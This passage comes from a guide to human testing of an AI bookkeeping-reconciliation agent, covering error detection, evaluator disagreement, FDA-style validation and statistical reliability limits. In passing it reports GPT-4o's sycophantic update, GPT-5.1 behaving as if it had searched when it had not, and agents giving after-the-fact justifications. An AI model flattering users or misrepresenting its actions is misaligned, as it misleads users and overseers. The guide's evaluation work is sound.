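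The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. This drop was fairly small, since the expected reward would have fallen from 45 cents to 25 if the tool had kept the same success rates. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have expected different results. Failures on easy diagrams didn't reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, so an accountant who sees an agent fail at something trivial may not become especially wary of it.

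The participants couldn't overlook any of these errors, because the researchers showed them whether each attempt had succeeded and then gave them a summary. At work, an accountant who notices fewer than half of an agent's errors will underestimate its error rate by more than half, and so may check it less.

Even errors that people notice may not make them more careful. Almost half of the language model users surveyed in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reported that false answers hadn't changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants corrected emissions tables that AI had filled in. The accuracy of the first three tables made no difference to how participants handled the next seven. Those with a favorable view of AI left more errors uncorrected throughout, which is another reason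 not to recruit only enthusiasts.

### Why participants can't judge the time they save

Participants may also misjudge how much an agent helps them. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 software developers to work in their own code repositories, which they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each one.

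Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They were experts doing familiar work, and they made this mistake even after weeks of practice with the tools.

The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is not a reliable guide to the effect of current agents. METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original study were about 18% faster with AI, but the plausible range was from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

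METR considers these figures unreliable and believes the true gain was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

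A survey avoids these problems but relies on respondents' own judgment, which the 2025 trial had called into question. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. One possible reason for the gap is that people use AI for extras, such as a dashboard, that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to make. METR's own employees, many of whom knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

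If an accountant says the agent saved her two hours, a finance study should treat that as a report of how the work felt. To measure the time saved, researchers could randomly assign comparable months of accounts to be reconciled with or without the agent, and time both. The time should include checking the output and fixing errors found later. Accountants who already depend on an agent may refuse to do the months without it, as the developers did, so the comparison is easiest before they come to depend on it. The invented study can't measure time saved, because nobody in it reconciles a full month by hand.

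Speed also has to be judged together with the detection rate. The easiest way for an accountant to reconcile accounts faster is to stop opening invoices, which may save a lot of time but let more errors into the books.

### Ways to catch more errors

Developers often begin with a warning or an explanation to help users notice errors, but neither is very dependable. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, a warning made people more likely to check AI summaries of sources but had no significant effect on how often they checked AI answers to math problems. Some participants trusted AI with math, and accountants may trust it with columns of figures too. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

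A second reviewer helps more, as Panko's groups of three showed. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) attributes the benefit entirely to combining what the members had already found individually. In that paper's own experiment, students worked alone, but when it pooled the results of every possible set of three, the average set had corrected 81% of the errors. So reviewers should work separately and then merge their lists. A joint meeting takes more time and may add nothing. A colleague who reads only the agent's report will also miss anything the report doesn't show.

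Software can easily recalculate every line. This would expose a bank fee posted twice, because the ledger would no longer agree with the bank statement, but not a payment matched to another customer's invoice for the same amount. Calculation errors are also a small part of the problem with strong agents. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' attempts with wrong final figures went wrong because the agent misread something or lacked professional judgment. Only 13% went wrong because of errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet.

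Checking against the original records is more promising. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FinVeriQA* with questions about company filings. They took 60 passages, changed the key figure in each to a plausible wrong one, and had a small language model answer from the altered text. An automated check that looked for the answer's figure in the altered passage flagged 35% of the wrong answers. It missed the rest because the wrong figure appeared in that passage. When the check used the original passage instead, it flagged 77%, including every error it had caught using the altered one.

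The 77% is an upper limit because the researchers supplied the correct passage, which a real check would have to find. The remaining answers passed the check because their wrong figures happened to appear somewhere in the original. With another small model, designed to reason before answering, the rates were 68% and 90%.

Running the agent several times and comparing the answers wouldn't have helped professionals notice the errors. The researchers asked the first model each question five times, and its answers agreed with each other about as often when the evidence was altered as when it was correct. Accuracy fell from 50% with correct evidence to zero with altered evidence.

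In a live trial of the same research assistant, a user asked about NVIDIA's revenue, and the assistant answered with sample figures for AMD, a rival chipmaker. Its built-in check passed the answer because every number matched the assistant's own notes. A reviewer should therefore confirm that a figure is for the right company, period and account, as well as confirming the amount.

For a reconciliation, this means downloading the statement from the bank instead of using the copy in the agent's report, and opening the customer's payment note instead of reading the agent's summary of it. People will check the originals more often if it is easy to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when this took extra effort. The developer could display the bank line, the invoice and the payment note beside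 each match, with a button to reject the match.

The developer should then test whether the new layout works, using a different set of accountants and the same planted errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) has a suitable design, in which machine-learning researchers look for planted errors in a paper that AI agents wrote. Two groups get the same paper and code, but one has help from auditing agents and the other may not use AI. For the reconciliation agent, one group would use the old layout and the other the new one. The developer would compare how many errors each group corrected, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took.

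## From session notes to a release decision

At the end of the invented study, the developer has notes and recordings from 16 sessions. The same fault may be described in several ways, and one remark may cover two faults. The team has to turn this material into a list of findings, decide which ones must delay the release, and check that the fixes work.

### Separating and checking the findings

Each finding should describe one failure, including what the agent did, how the accountant responded, and what the ledger would have contained afterwards. A note such as "confused by the matches, missed the duplicate" has to be split into two findings, because the confusing layout and the duplicate posting probably have different causes.

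The team then checks each finding against the answer key to see whether the agent was wrong, and against the log of its tool calls to see what it did. Suppose an accountant complains that the agent left out a bank fee. If the key shows that the fee belongs to April rather than March, the agent was right to leave it out, and the finding is that it didn't explain why. If the fee does belong to March, the log may show that the agent never read that line or that it read the line and dropped it, and these two faults need different repairs.

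Some errors come from the test itself. An accountant reviewing the synthetic file might ignore a payment to an unfamiliar supplier because every supplier of a made-up company is unfamiliar to her. The FDA calls such errors test artifacts and accepts that the test caused them when the interviews support it. It also warns that a study with many artifacts may need repeating under more realistic conditions.

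### Rating severity apart from frequency

The team rates severity by the harm a failure could cause if nobody caught it later. In the invented study, it uses three levels.

| Severity (invented study) | Meaning | Example | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | It could cause a serious harm of the kind in the hazard table | The company pays a supplier twice | Blocks release until a fix passes a retest |
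| Moderate | It leaves a wrong record but does limited harm, even if nobody corrects it | A small stationery bill is in the wrong expense account | The developer fixes it or publishes it as a known limitation |
| Minor | It wastes time but leaves the records right | The accountant takes a minute to find the unmatched lines | The developer fixes it when convenient |

Frequency needs its own columns, one for how many ledgers the error appeared in and another for how many of the accountants who encountered it let it through. Some teams multiply severity by frequency to get a single score, which can rank minor problems above serious ones. A double payment with a severity of 10 that one accountant encountered scores 10, while a badly placed button with a severity of 1 that annoyed 12 accountants scores 12.

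A serious failure can block release even if only one participant met it. The FDA treats validation as mainly qualitative. Validation is meant to find which part of the design caused an error, and the agency sets no acceptable number of errors. In a small sample, the developer also can't tell from a single case whether a failure is rare or common. If a failure affects 1% of customers, there is about a 14% chance that exactly one of 16 participants will meet it. If it affects 20% of customers, the chance is about 11%. Even at 1%, the failure would affect 100 of a product's 10,000 customers.

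The FDA allows some serious errors to remain if the manufacturer shows that reducing them further is impossible or impractical and that the benefits outweigh the risk. In one of its hypothetical cases, people testing a blood glucose meter had read the warning about infection but still didn't disinfect the finger before pricking it, because they didn't do so at home. A redesigned meter probably wouldn't have changed their habit. But the FDA does not accept a promise to fix a correctable flaw in the next version.

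### The evaluator effect

People who analyze the same sessions often produce different lists of problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyze four recorded sessions. Together they found 93 problems. Only 20% of these appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe problems from the combined list, and no problem appeared in all four top tens. Eleven problems appeared in more than one top ten, and four of those had been missed by at least two evaluators when they watched the recordings.

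Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviewed eleven studies of three common evaluation methods, including thinking aloud. The usual measure of agreement is the number of problems that both evaluators found, divided by the number that either found. If one person finds 14 problems, another finds 17, and 10 are the same, the agreement is:

10 ÷ (14 + 17 − 10) = 48%

Average agreement between pairs of evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. Experienced evaluators also disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

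A later study, *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), used 19 experienced professionals, nine of whom watched recordings of moderated sessions with five users. On average, each of the nine reported only 33% of the problems the group reported. For problems that at least one of them considered critical or serious, the figure was 50%. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% were critical to one person and minor to another.

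These figures come from websites and other ordinary software. An answer key should reduce disagreement about whether an agent made a false match. But evaluators can still disagree about what caused the error, how much harm it could do, and whether an accountant who paused over the line had noticed it.

The simplest remedy is to have at least two people analyze every session independently and then reconcile their lists. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues describe four researchers who watched 16 recordings of people booking flights. Together they wrote down 119 issues. Removing duplicates within each person's list left 101, and merging issues that different people had described in different words left 61. Of those, 23 were design suggestions or harmless observations, so the final list had 38 problems. Eighteen of the 38 were each found by only one researcher.

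The researchers had no written rules about what counted as a problem, and some recorded their own confusion instead of the participant's. In the finance study, both evaluators should use the same severity scale and definitions of success, and at least one of them should know how to reconcile accounts. They should rate each finding before they see each other's ratings. If one rates a finding serious and the other minor, the team should treat it as serious until the evidence shows otherwise. The team should also keep a finding that only one evaluator listed if the recording supports it.

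A team can merge findings that should stay separate. Two false matches may look identical on screen even though one came from equal amounts and the other from a damaged file. If the team merges them, it may fix one cause and believe it has fixed both.

### Tracing the cause

For each error, the team looks for the part of the system that it would have to change to prevent a repeat.

| Possible cause | Invented example | How to check |
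|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent has the right payment note but misreads it | Give the same material to the model several times, then try another model |
| Retrieved data | The agent reads last year's customer list | Compare the files in the log with the correct ones |
| Tool | The posting software records one entry twice | Repeat the same tool call without the model |
| Interface | The payer's name is hidden in a collapsed column | Show the name and test with other accountants |
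| Instructions | The developer told the agent to match on amount alone | Change the instruction and rerun the task |
| User | The accountant sees the wrong payer but approves anyway | Compare the recording with her explanation and her normal procedure |

Several causes often contribute to the same error, so the team should change one thing at a time. It should also repeat each run, because an agent may get a line right the second time by chance. The agent's explanation of a match is weak evidence, since it may be a plausible account written after the fact.

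The team should rule out other causes before blaming the user. In a hypothetical case from the FDA, three participants start flushing out an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. In interviews, they explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and in the retest nobody makes the error or reports difficulty. Without the interviews, an observer might have blamed carelessness, and the manufacturer might have added a paragraph to the manual instead of redesigning the screen.

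### Fixes that still need testing

The FDA doesn't accept a new warning or more training as a remedy for errors on critical tasks unless the manufacturer has data showing that it reduces the risk enough. Users forget training, and a warning can lose its effect through overuse. In another of the agency's examples, someone ignores a device's overheating alert because the device has given so many false alarms, and the first remedy the agency lists is to reduce the false alarms. Users would probably also ignore "please verify" if an agent attached it to all 200 lines.

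Design changes need retesting too, because they can introduce new errors. The retest need only cover the tasks that the change affects. When a manufacturer modifies a product to correct a known problem, the FDA also suggests showing participants the old and new designs and asking whether the change could cause other difficulties. For an agent, these opinions can help find side effects, but the developer still has to measure whether new participants catch the error.

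In the invented study, the accountants noticed 45% of the planted errors, so the developer can't justify leaving a false match unfixed by saying that the accountant will review it.

### A finding about shortened reference numbers

In the invented study, one accountant's bank gives every payment an 18-digit reference. She opens the bank's file and the ledger's file in Excel, tidies them as she does each month, and gives them to the agent. Excel changes every digit after the fifteenth to zero, as Microsoft's *Last digits are changed to zeros when you type long numbers* explains, so two different payments now have the same reference.

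| Payment (invented study) | Full reference | Reference in Excel | On the bank statement? | In the ledger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,850 to a courier | 204518830072615437 | 204518830072615000 | Yes | No, nobody recorded it |
| $1,850 to a cleaning company | 204518830072615482 | 204518830072615000 | No, the bank rejected it | Yes |

The agent matches the courier's payment on the statement to the cleaning company's payment in the ledger. Both lines belong on the unmatched list, but the amounts agree, so the report looks normal and the accountant accepts it. The second researcher finds the error by comparing the report with the answer key, which the team built from the bank's original statement.

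Both evaluators rate the finding as serious. The ledger still shows a debt to the courier, so the company may pay the courier twice, while the cleaning company goes unpaid. The hazard table covered only false matches between customers, so the team adds a row for suppliers. Nobody else encountered the error, but the team searches the other 15 ledgers for references longer than 15 digits to see who else could have.

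The log shows that the agent received the shortened references and that its matching tool treated an identical reference and amount as proof of a match. The false match disappears when the team reruns the task several times with the full references, and also when it keeps the shortened references but requires the payees' names to agree. So the damaged data and the matching rule both contributed. The accountant prepared the file in her usual way, which the agent's instructions did not rule out.

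Microsoft's workaround is to type a single quotation mark before the number. That is impractical for a whole bank statement, and it can't restore digits that are already lost. Instead, the developer has the agent read the bank's original file and treat references as text. The agent also compares payees' names and rejects any file that stores references of more than 15 digits as numbers.

The agent passes the first retest, on the same ledger. But when the team reruns the other ledgers, the agent no longer matches reference 00123 to 123, because they differ as text. The developer corrects this and then watches new accountants deal with the refusal message. One converts the shortened numbers to text and uploads the file again, and the agent accepts it although the last digits are still wrong. The developer rewrites the message to ask for the bank's original file and adds a check for several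 long references that end in the same zeros. Both changes go into another round of sessions, and the finding blocks release until the new version passes.

### Permanent tests and changed models

Once the team has fixed a failure, it should turn that failure into a test that software can repeat. Zhou (2026) describes a way to do this in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, based on earlier research, regulators' guidance and experience with an assistant in clinical research software. Experts first assemble a golden set of typical requests, with reference answers or facts that a correct answer must contain. The developer then keeps a smaller, fixed regression suite of the most important cases and previously observed failures.

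The suite runs again whenever the model, the instructions or the method of finding documents changes, or after a major update to the documents. The software checks whether the new answers break a rule, for example by introducing a factual error or leaking private data. Their wording can differ from that of the old answers.

The test for the shortened references is a small synthetic ledger containing the courier's and the cleaning company's payments. The agent passes if it leaves both unmatched. Other versions of the file use 15-digit and 16-digit references, because Excel's limit is 15 digits, and one contains the reference 00123. Synthetic records are better here than the accountant's own because her employer agreed to a study but not to having its records stored indefinitely.

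Zhou also recommends dividing the tests by layer: the filters that block forbidden content, the part that assembles instructions and documents for the model, and the surrounding application that people see. This makes it easier to locate the fault when a test fails. Developers should decide in advance which results block release and which call for further review, and have one group run the tests and another review the results. The framework is a proposal, so its value depends on whether a company follows its own thresholds when a launch date is near.

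A regression suite can show that a new model repeats an old error, but not whether accountants will notice the new model's errors. The 45% detection rate applies to six particular mistakes, presented in the old model's wording.

The developer can first run the new model on the old ledgers, if the employers' permission still covers this, and compare the results with the answer keys. This step needs no participants. If the new model makes different errors or explains them differently, the team should plant examples of these in a new file and repeat the silent review with accountants who haven't seen the old file. Model providers sometimes release new versions on their own schedule, so the developer also needs a way to know when the model has changed.

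### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer may have to decide whether a few testers' unease should outweigh good scores. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The company gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model were less sure, and some said its behavior felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and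 style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had no test for it in its release process.

OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

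The testers' concern deserved more weight because the favorable measures were poorly suited to detecting this failure. People often like agreement, so a sycophantic model can get higher ratings. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. An accounting agent could similarly get good ratings by matching lines it should have left unmatched.

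One episode can't show how often such unease is justified. This one became well known because the testers turned out to be right, and nobody publishes an explanation of a vague worry that proved unfounded. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that models often seem odd during development, that what is wrong with them is hard to identify, and that relying on qualitative judgment feels risky. The testers were also OpenAI's own model designers, not outside professionals checking work in their field.

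A sensible rule is to delay the release until someone has tested each concern an expert raises. If two accountants say that the matches look too tidy, the team can pull a random sample of matched lines and compare them with the source documents. A good average satisfaction score wouldn't show whether the accountants are right. If the sample contains no false matches, the team has a reason to proceed, though a small sample could still miss a rare error.

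OpenAI made similar changes to how it decides whether to release a model. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to include known limitations in future release notes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had promised to address the sycophancy itself by changing training and the model's instructions.

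### What a published report should disclose

Readers can't judge a study if they're told only that it took place. The FDA's outline for a human factors report starts with the conclusion and the remaining risks, then supplies the evidence. A report on an agent can follow the same order, adding information about the model and its errors. Microsoft's account of its Excel reconciliation feature gives the type of participant and some known limitations but omits nearly everything else on the list below.

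- **Conclusion:** what the developer decided, the rule it used, the serious risks that remain, and any expert concerns it overruled
- **Product:** the versions of the agent and model, the tools and permissions, and any changes since the sessions
- **Participants:** their number, jobs and experience, how the team recruited and paid them, and any ties to the developer
- **Tasks:** the critical tasks, the possible harms, and the definitions of success written before testing
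- **Data:** the source of the records, how the team built the answer key, and how many lines it excluded
- **Sessions:** what participants knew about the agent, when they thought aloud, and where the moderator helped
- **Agent errors:** the number and type, out of how many lines and runs
- **Human review:** the detection rate for each planted error, the corrections and false alarms, and how many participants suspected a test
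- **Serious failures:** every one, including those that only one participant met, with the cause and any attempt by the agent to exceed its permissions
- **Analysis:** how many people coded the sessions, how far they agreed before discussion, and which errors they dismissed as test artifacts
- **Fixes:** what the developer changed, how it retested each change, and which fixes it hasn't tested

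## How far the results can be generalized

One well-documented case proves that a failure exists. When the agent in the invented study matched a courier's payment to a cleaning company's, the developer didn't need a second example before fixing the fault. Estimating how often the fault occurs takes more data. One of the 16 accountants (about 6%) encountered it, but at 95% confidence the true share of companies could be from 0.2% to 30%. Showing that a failure is rare is harder still, because a small study may contain no failures by chance.

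### The upper limit after no failures

In the invented study, none of the 16 accountants met a harmful posting in their own books, meaning a wrong entry that the agent wrote into the ledger and that could cause serious harm. Suppose each accountant had the same chance, p, of meeting one. As in the discovery formula, the chance that all 16 avoid it is (1 − p)^16. If p were 30%, only about three studies in 1,000 would come out clean, so a rate that high is hard to believe. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

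(1 − p)^16 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

At 95% confidence, the study can't rule out a harmful posting for as many as 17% of customers, or about one in six. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The probability that the true rate is below 17% also depends on what the developer knew about the agent before the study, which the formula doesn't include, so that probability isn't necessarily 95%.

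For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The agent's matches provide a larger sample. After fixing the shortened reference numbers, the team ran the final version on all 16 ledgers again and found no serious errors in about 3,200 matches, counting one decision for each bank line. If the matches are independent, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 3 ÷ 3,200, or about 0.09%.

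That figure is biased in the agent's favor, because the developer had just used these ledgers to repair it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that in safety-critical software, only a long run without failures can give confidence that a fix hasn't introduced a new fault. Sixteen new ledgers would be a fairer test.

The team should also decide the number of ledgers in advance. If it keeps adding ledgers until the limit looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that remains valid whenever the developer stops testing. It sets a limit on the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey species. If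 many of the species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. The method needs test tasks that resemble customers' tasks, or differ from them in a known way. It does not account for how severe the unseen failure would be, so a developer would have to judge that separately.

### Errors that cluster

Matches in the same set of books are rarely independent. If a company's bank shortens payers' names, the agent may get several of that company's matches wrong and not make the same mistake at other companies. Two hundred matches from one company therefore provide less information than one match from each of 200 companies.

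The intraclass correlation measures this clustering. It is 0 if errors are no more alike within a company than between companies, and 1 if each company's matches are either all right or all wrong. In the invented study, the correlation is 0.05 and each company has 200 lines, so the sample shrinks by a factor of:

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95

The 3,200 matches are then worth about 292 independent ones (3,200 ÷ 10.95), and the upper limit rises to about 1% (3 ÷ 292).

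| Assumption (invented study) | Independent matches | Upper limit | Serious errors per million transactions | In a company with 200 bank lines a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matches are independent | 3,200 | 0.09% | Up to about 940 | Up to one every five months |
| Errors cluster within companies | 292 | 1% | Up to about 10,000 | Up to two a month |

To lower the limit much further, the team has to recruit more companies, because more records from the same ones would hardly help. At this correlation, one company's records are never equivalent to more than 20 independent matches (1 ÷ 0.05), so even years of records from 16 companies would be equivalent to at most 320.

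The correlation is partly a guess, because the final version made no serious errors and the team therefore can't observe whether such errors cluster. It could measure how minor errors cluster, but serious ones may behave differently. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give two reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures often arrive one after another, and a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, which makes the next failure more likely. Similarly, an agent that confuses two customers on one line of a statement might keep confusing them in the rest of it.

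Both limits in the table also hold only if the team noticed every serious error. If the answer keys missed half of them, the limits would roughly double. The team also left out lines for which the documents didn't establish the right answer, and some of those could be serious errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which the records of a vehicle's software may not show which kinds of failure occurred. It calculates the confidence for each possibility and uses the lowest. The finance team could recalculate its limits, counting every doubtful line as an error.

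Readers can check a claim of "no serious errors" only if the developer gives the number of companies, matches and runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, each of which the model could attempt 30 times. If a developer reports 0% without giving the total, the figure could be a small percentage rounded down.

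### Why testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates

Some aircraft equipment must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argued that no feasible amount of testing can show that complex software meets such a requirement. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and the tester knows nothing else about it. By their calculation, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

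t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without a failure. A tester would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't avoid the problem. The faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

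Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy under test would take more than a million years, on average, to fail. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

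Accounting doesn't need the reliability of an aircraft, but the test samples required become impractically large well before that level. To show that an agent makes fewer than one serious error per million matches, a developer needs about three million independent matches with no serious errors. If errors cluster as they do in the invented study, the developer needs about 33 million bank lines, or 164,000 ledgers of 200 lines, each with an answer key.

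Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive input in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A reconciliation agent is closer to this case than an autopilot, because a developer can run many copies on old ledgers without waiting for each month to end. But someone has to check the answers, which often takes longer than running the program.

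Synthetic ledgers come with the correct matches, so software could check millions of them. The resulting limit would apply only to synthetic ledgers, which may lack the difficulties that cause serious errors in real ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar shift in their own field, where faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible and doubt had shifted to whether the tests could be trusted, including whether they could detect a failure. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the cost of collecting more.

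### Combining tests with prior knowledge

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have records of earlier versions, or a proof that part of the software works as specified. Bayesian methods start with a degree of belief based on such knowledge and update it with the test results. But a full calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so many.

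In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced a more cautious approach, in which an expert states only a limited belief and the calculation uses the least favorable assumption about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this approach to road tests of autonomous vehicles.

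As an invented example, suppose an expert is 80% confident that the reconciliation agent makes at most one serious error in 10,000 matches. The developer wants to claim at most one in 1,000. The least favorable assumption is that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 if the expert is right, and just over one in 1,000 if the expert is wrong, because those two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart. After 292 independent matches without a serious error, the confidence in the claim is:

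0.8 × 0.9999^292 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999^292 + 0.2 × 0.999^292) ≈ 84%

The test raised the confidence from 80% to 84%. With 3,200 independent matches, it would be nearly 99%. The 292 matches alone couldn't support a limit below 1%, so the expert's knowledge allows a stronger claim. But nearly all the confidence comes from the expert's initial 80%, and the calculation can't show whether that figure was sensible. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) acknowledges, the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow.

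Littlewood and Strigini doubted that strong initial beliefs were usually justified. Suppose a company's development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and an assessor knows nothing else. The expected chance that the next project will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is only 86% after five successes. They concluded that combining a good track record with clean tests raises confidence, but not dramatically.

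Testing can be futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence. Salako and Zhao show that, if an assessor allows for dependence between runs, further successes can eventually lower confidence in the system. An unreliable system can go for long periods without failure if its failures come in long bursts, so a very long series of successes may begin to look like one of those periods.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A developer can also design a system so that its software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention guidelines for British nuclear plants that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs greater safety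 must therefore have separate safeguards. Similarly, a finance company could have its payment software block a second payment of the same invoice, regardless of what the agent posted.

### Other companies, months and models

An upper limit calculated from a sample applies only to the population that the sample represents. The 16 accountants in the invented study volunteered, use the same accounting system and work in one country. Even with 16,000 such accountants, the developer would learn little about how the agent handles exports from another system or payment notes in another language.

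Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A developer entering a new market therefore needs ledgers from that market, checked by people who work there, because adding a safety margin to the old error rate isn't enough.

Companies also change the software they buy. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* describes an evaluation of how the United States certified electronic health records, the systems in which hospitals keep patients' data. The required usability tests didn't include representative users or real clinical scenarios, or simulate the changes that each hospital made to its settings. Companies similarly define their own accounts and approval rules in accounting software. An agent that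 works correctly with the standard settings may record costs in the wrong account when a company has renamed half its accounts.

The 17% limit also covers only one month per accountant. If the months were independent, a customer with a 17% risk every month would have an 89% chance of at least one harmful posting in a year. Some months are harder than others, so a study that uses only March and April won't show how the agent handles year-end adjustments.

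Results may not last even if the customers stay the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT across several OpenAI models. For a typical kind, the rate varied more within one model's time in service than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The largest changes came with new models. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, a new failure that no one could have predicted from a low rate in the old model.

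### From observed sessions to daily work

In the invented study, each accountant reviews one file with no phone calls and a researcher beside her, but at the end of a real month she may have a dozen accounts to close by evening. The FDA recommends testing a medical device in actual use when a simulation can't reproduce the relevant conditions. Results from testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room, for instance, may not apply in a patient's home. The agency recommends simulated tests first, so that the device is reasonably safe before anyone depends on it. It also warns that participants in clinical studies usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

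Pressure at work seems to contribute to safety incidents. In the national survey described in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, nearly a quarter of Swiss physicians said they had experienced a safety incident involving their electronic record system in the previous four weeks. Many incidents arose from a combination of the software and conditions such as workload or multitasking. The survey relied on physicians' own reports and didn't compare busy days with quiet ones, so it can't show how much a busy day raises the risk.

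A finance team could hold some sessions during a real month-end, with the usual interruptions but still on a copy of the ledger. It could hold more three months later, when the accountants are used to the agent. Practice may help them, but it doesn't remove design faults. In *Medication Safety Amid Technological Change*, researchers preparing a hospital's nurses for a new record system also tested the old one and found serious usability problems that the nurses' long experience hadn't overcome. The study covered one hospital and only some of the nurses' tasks.

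### Whether tests before release predict later harm

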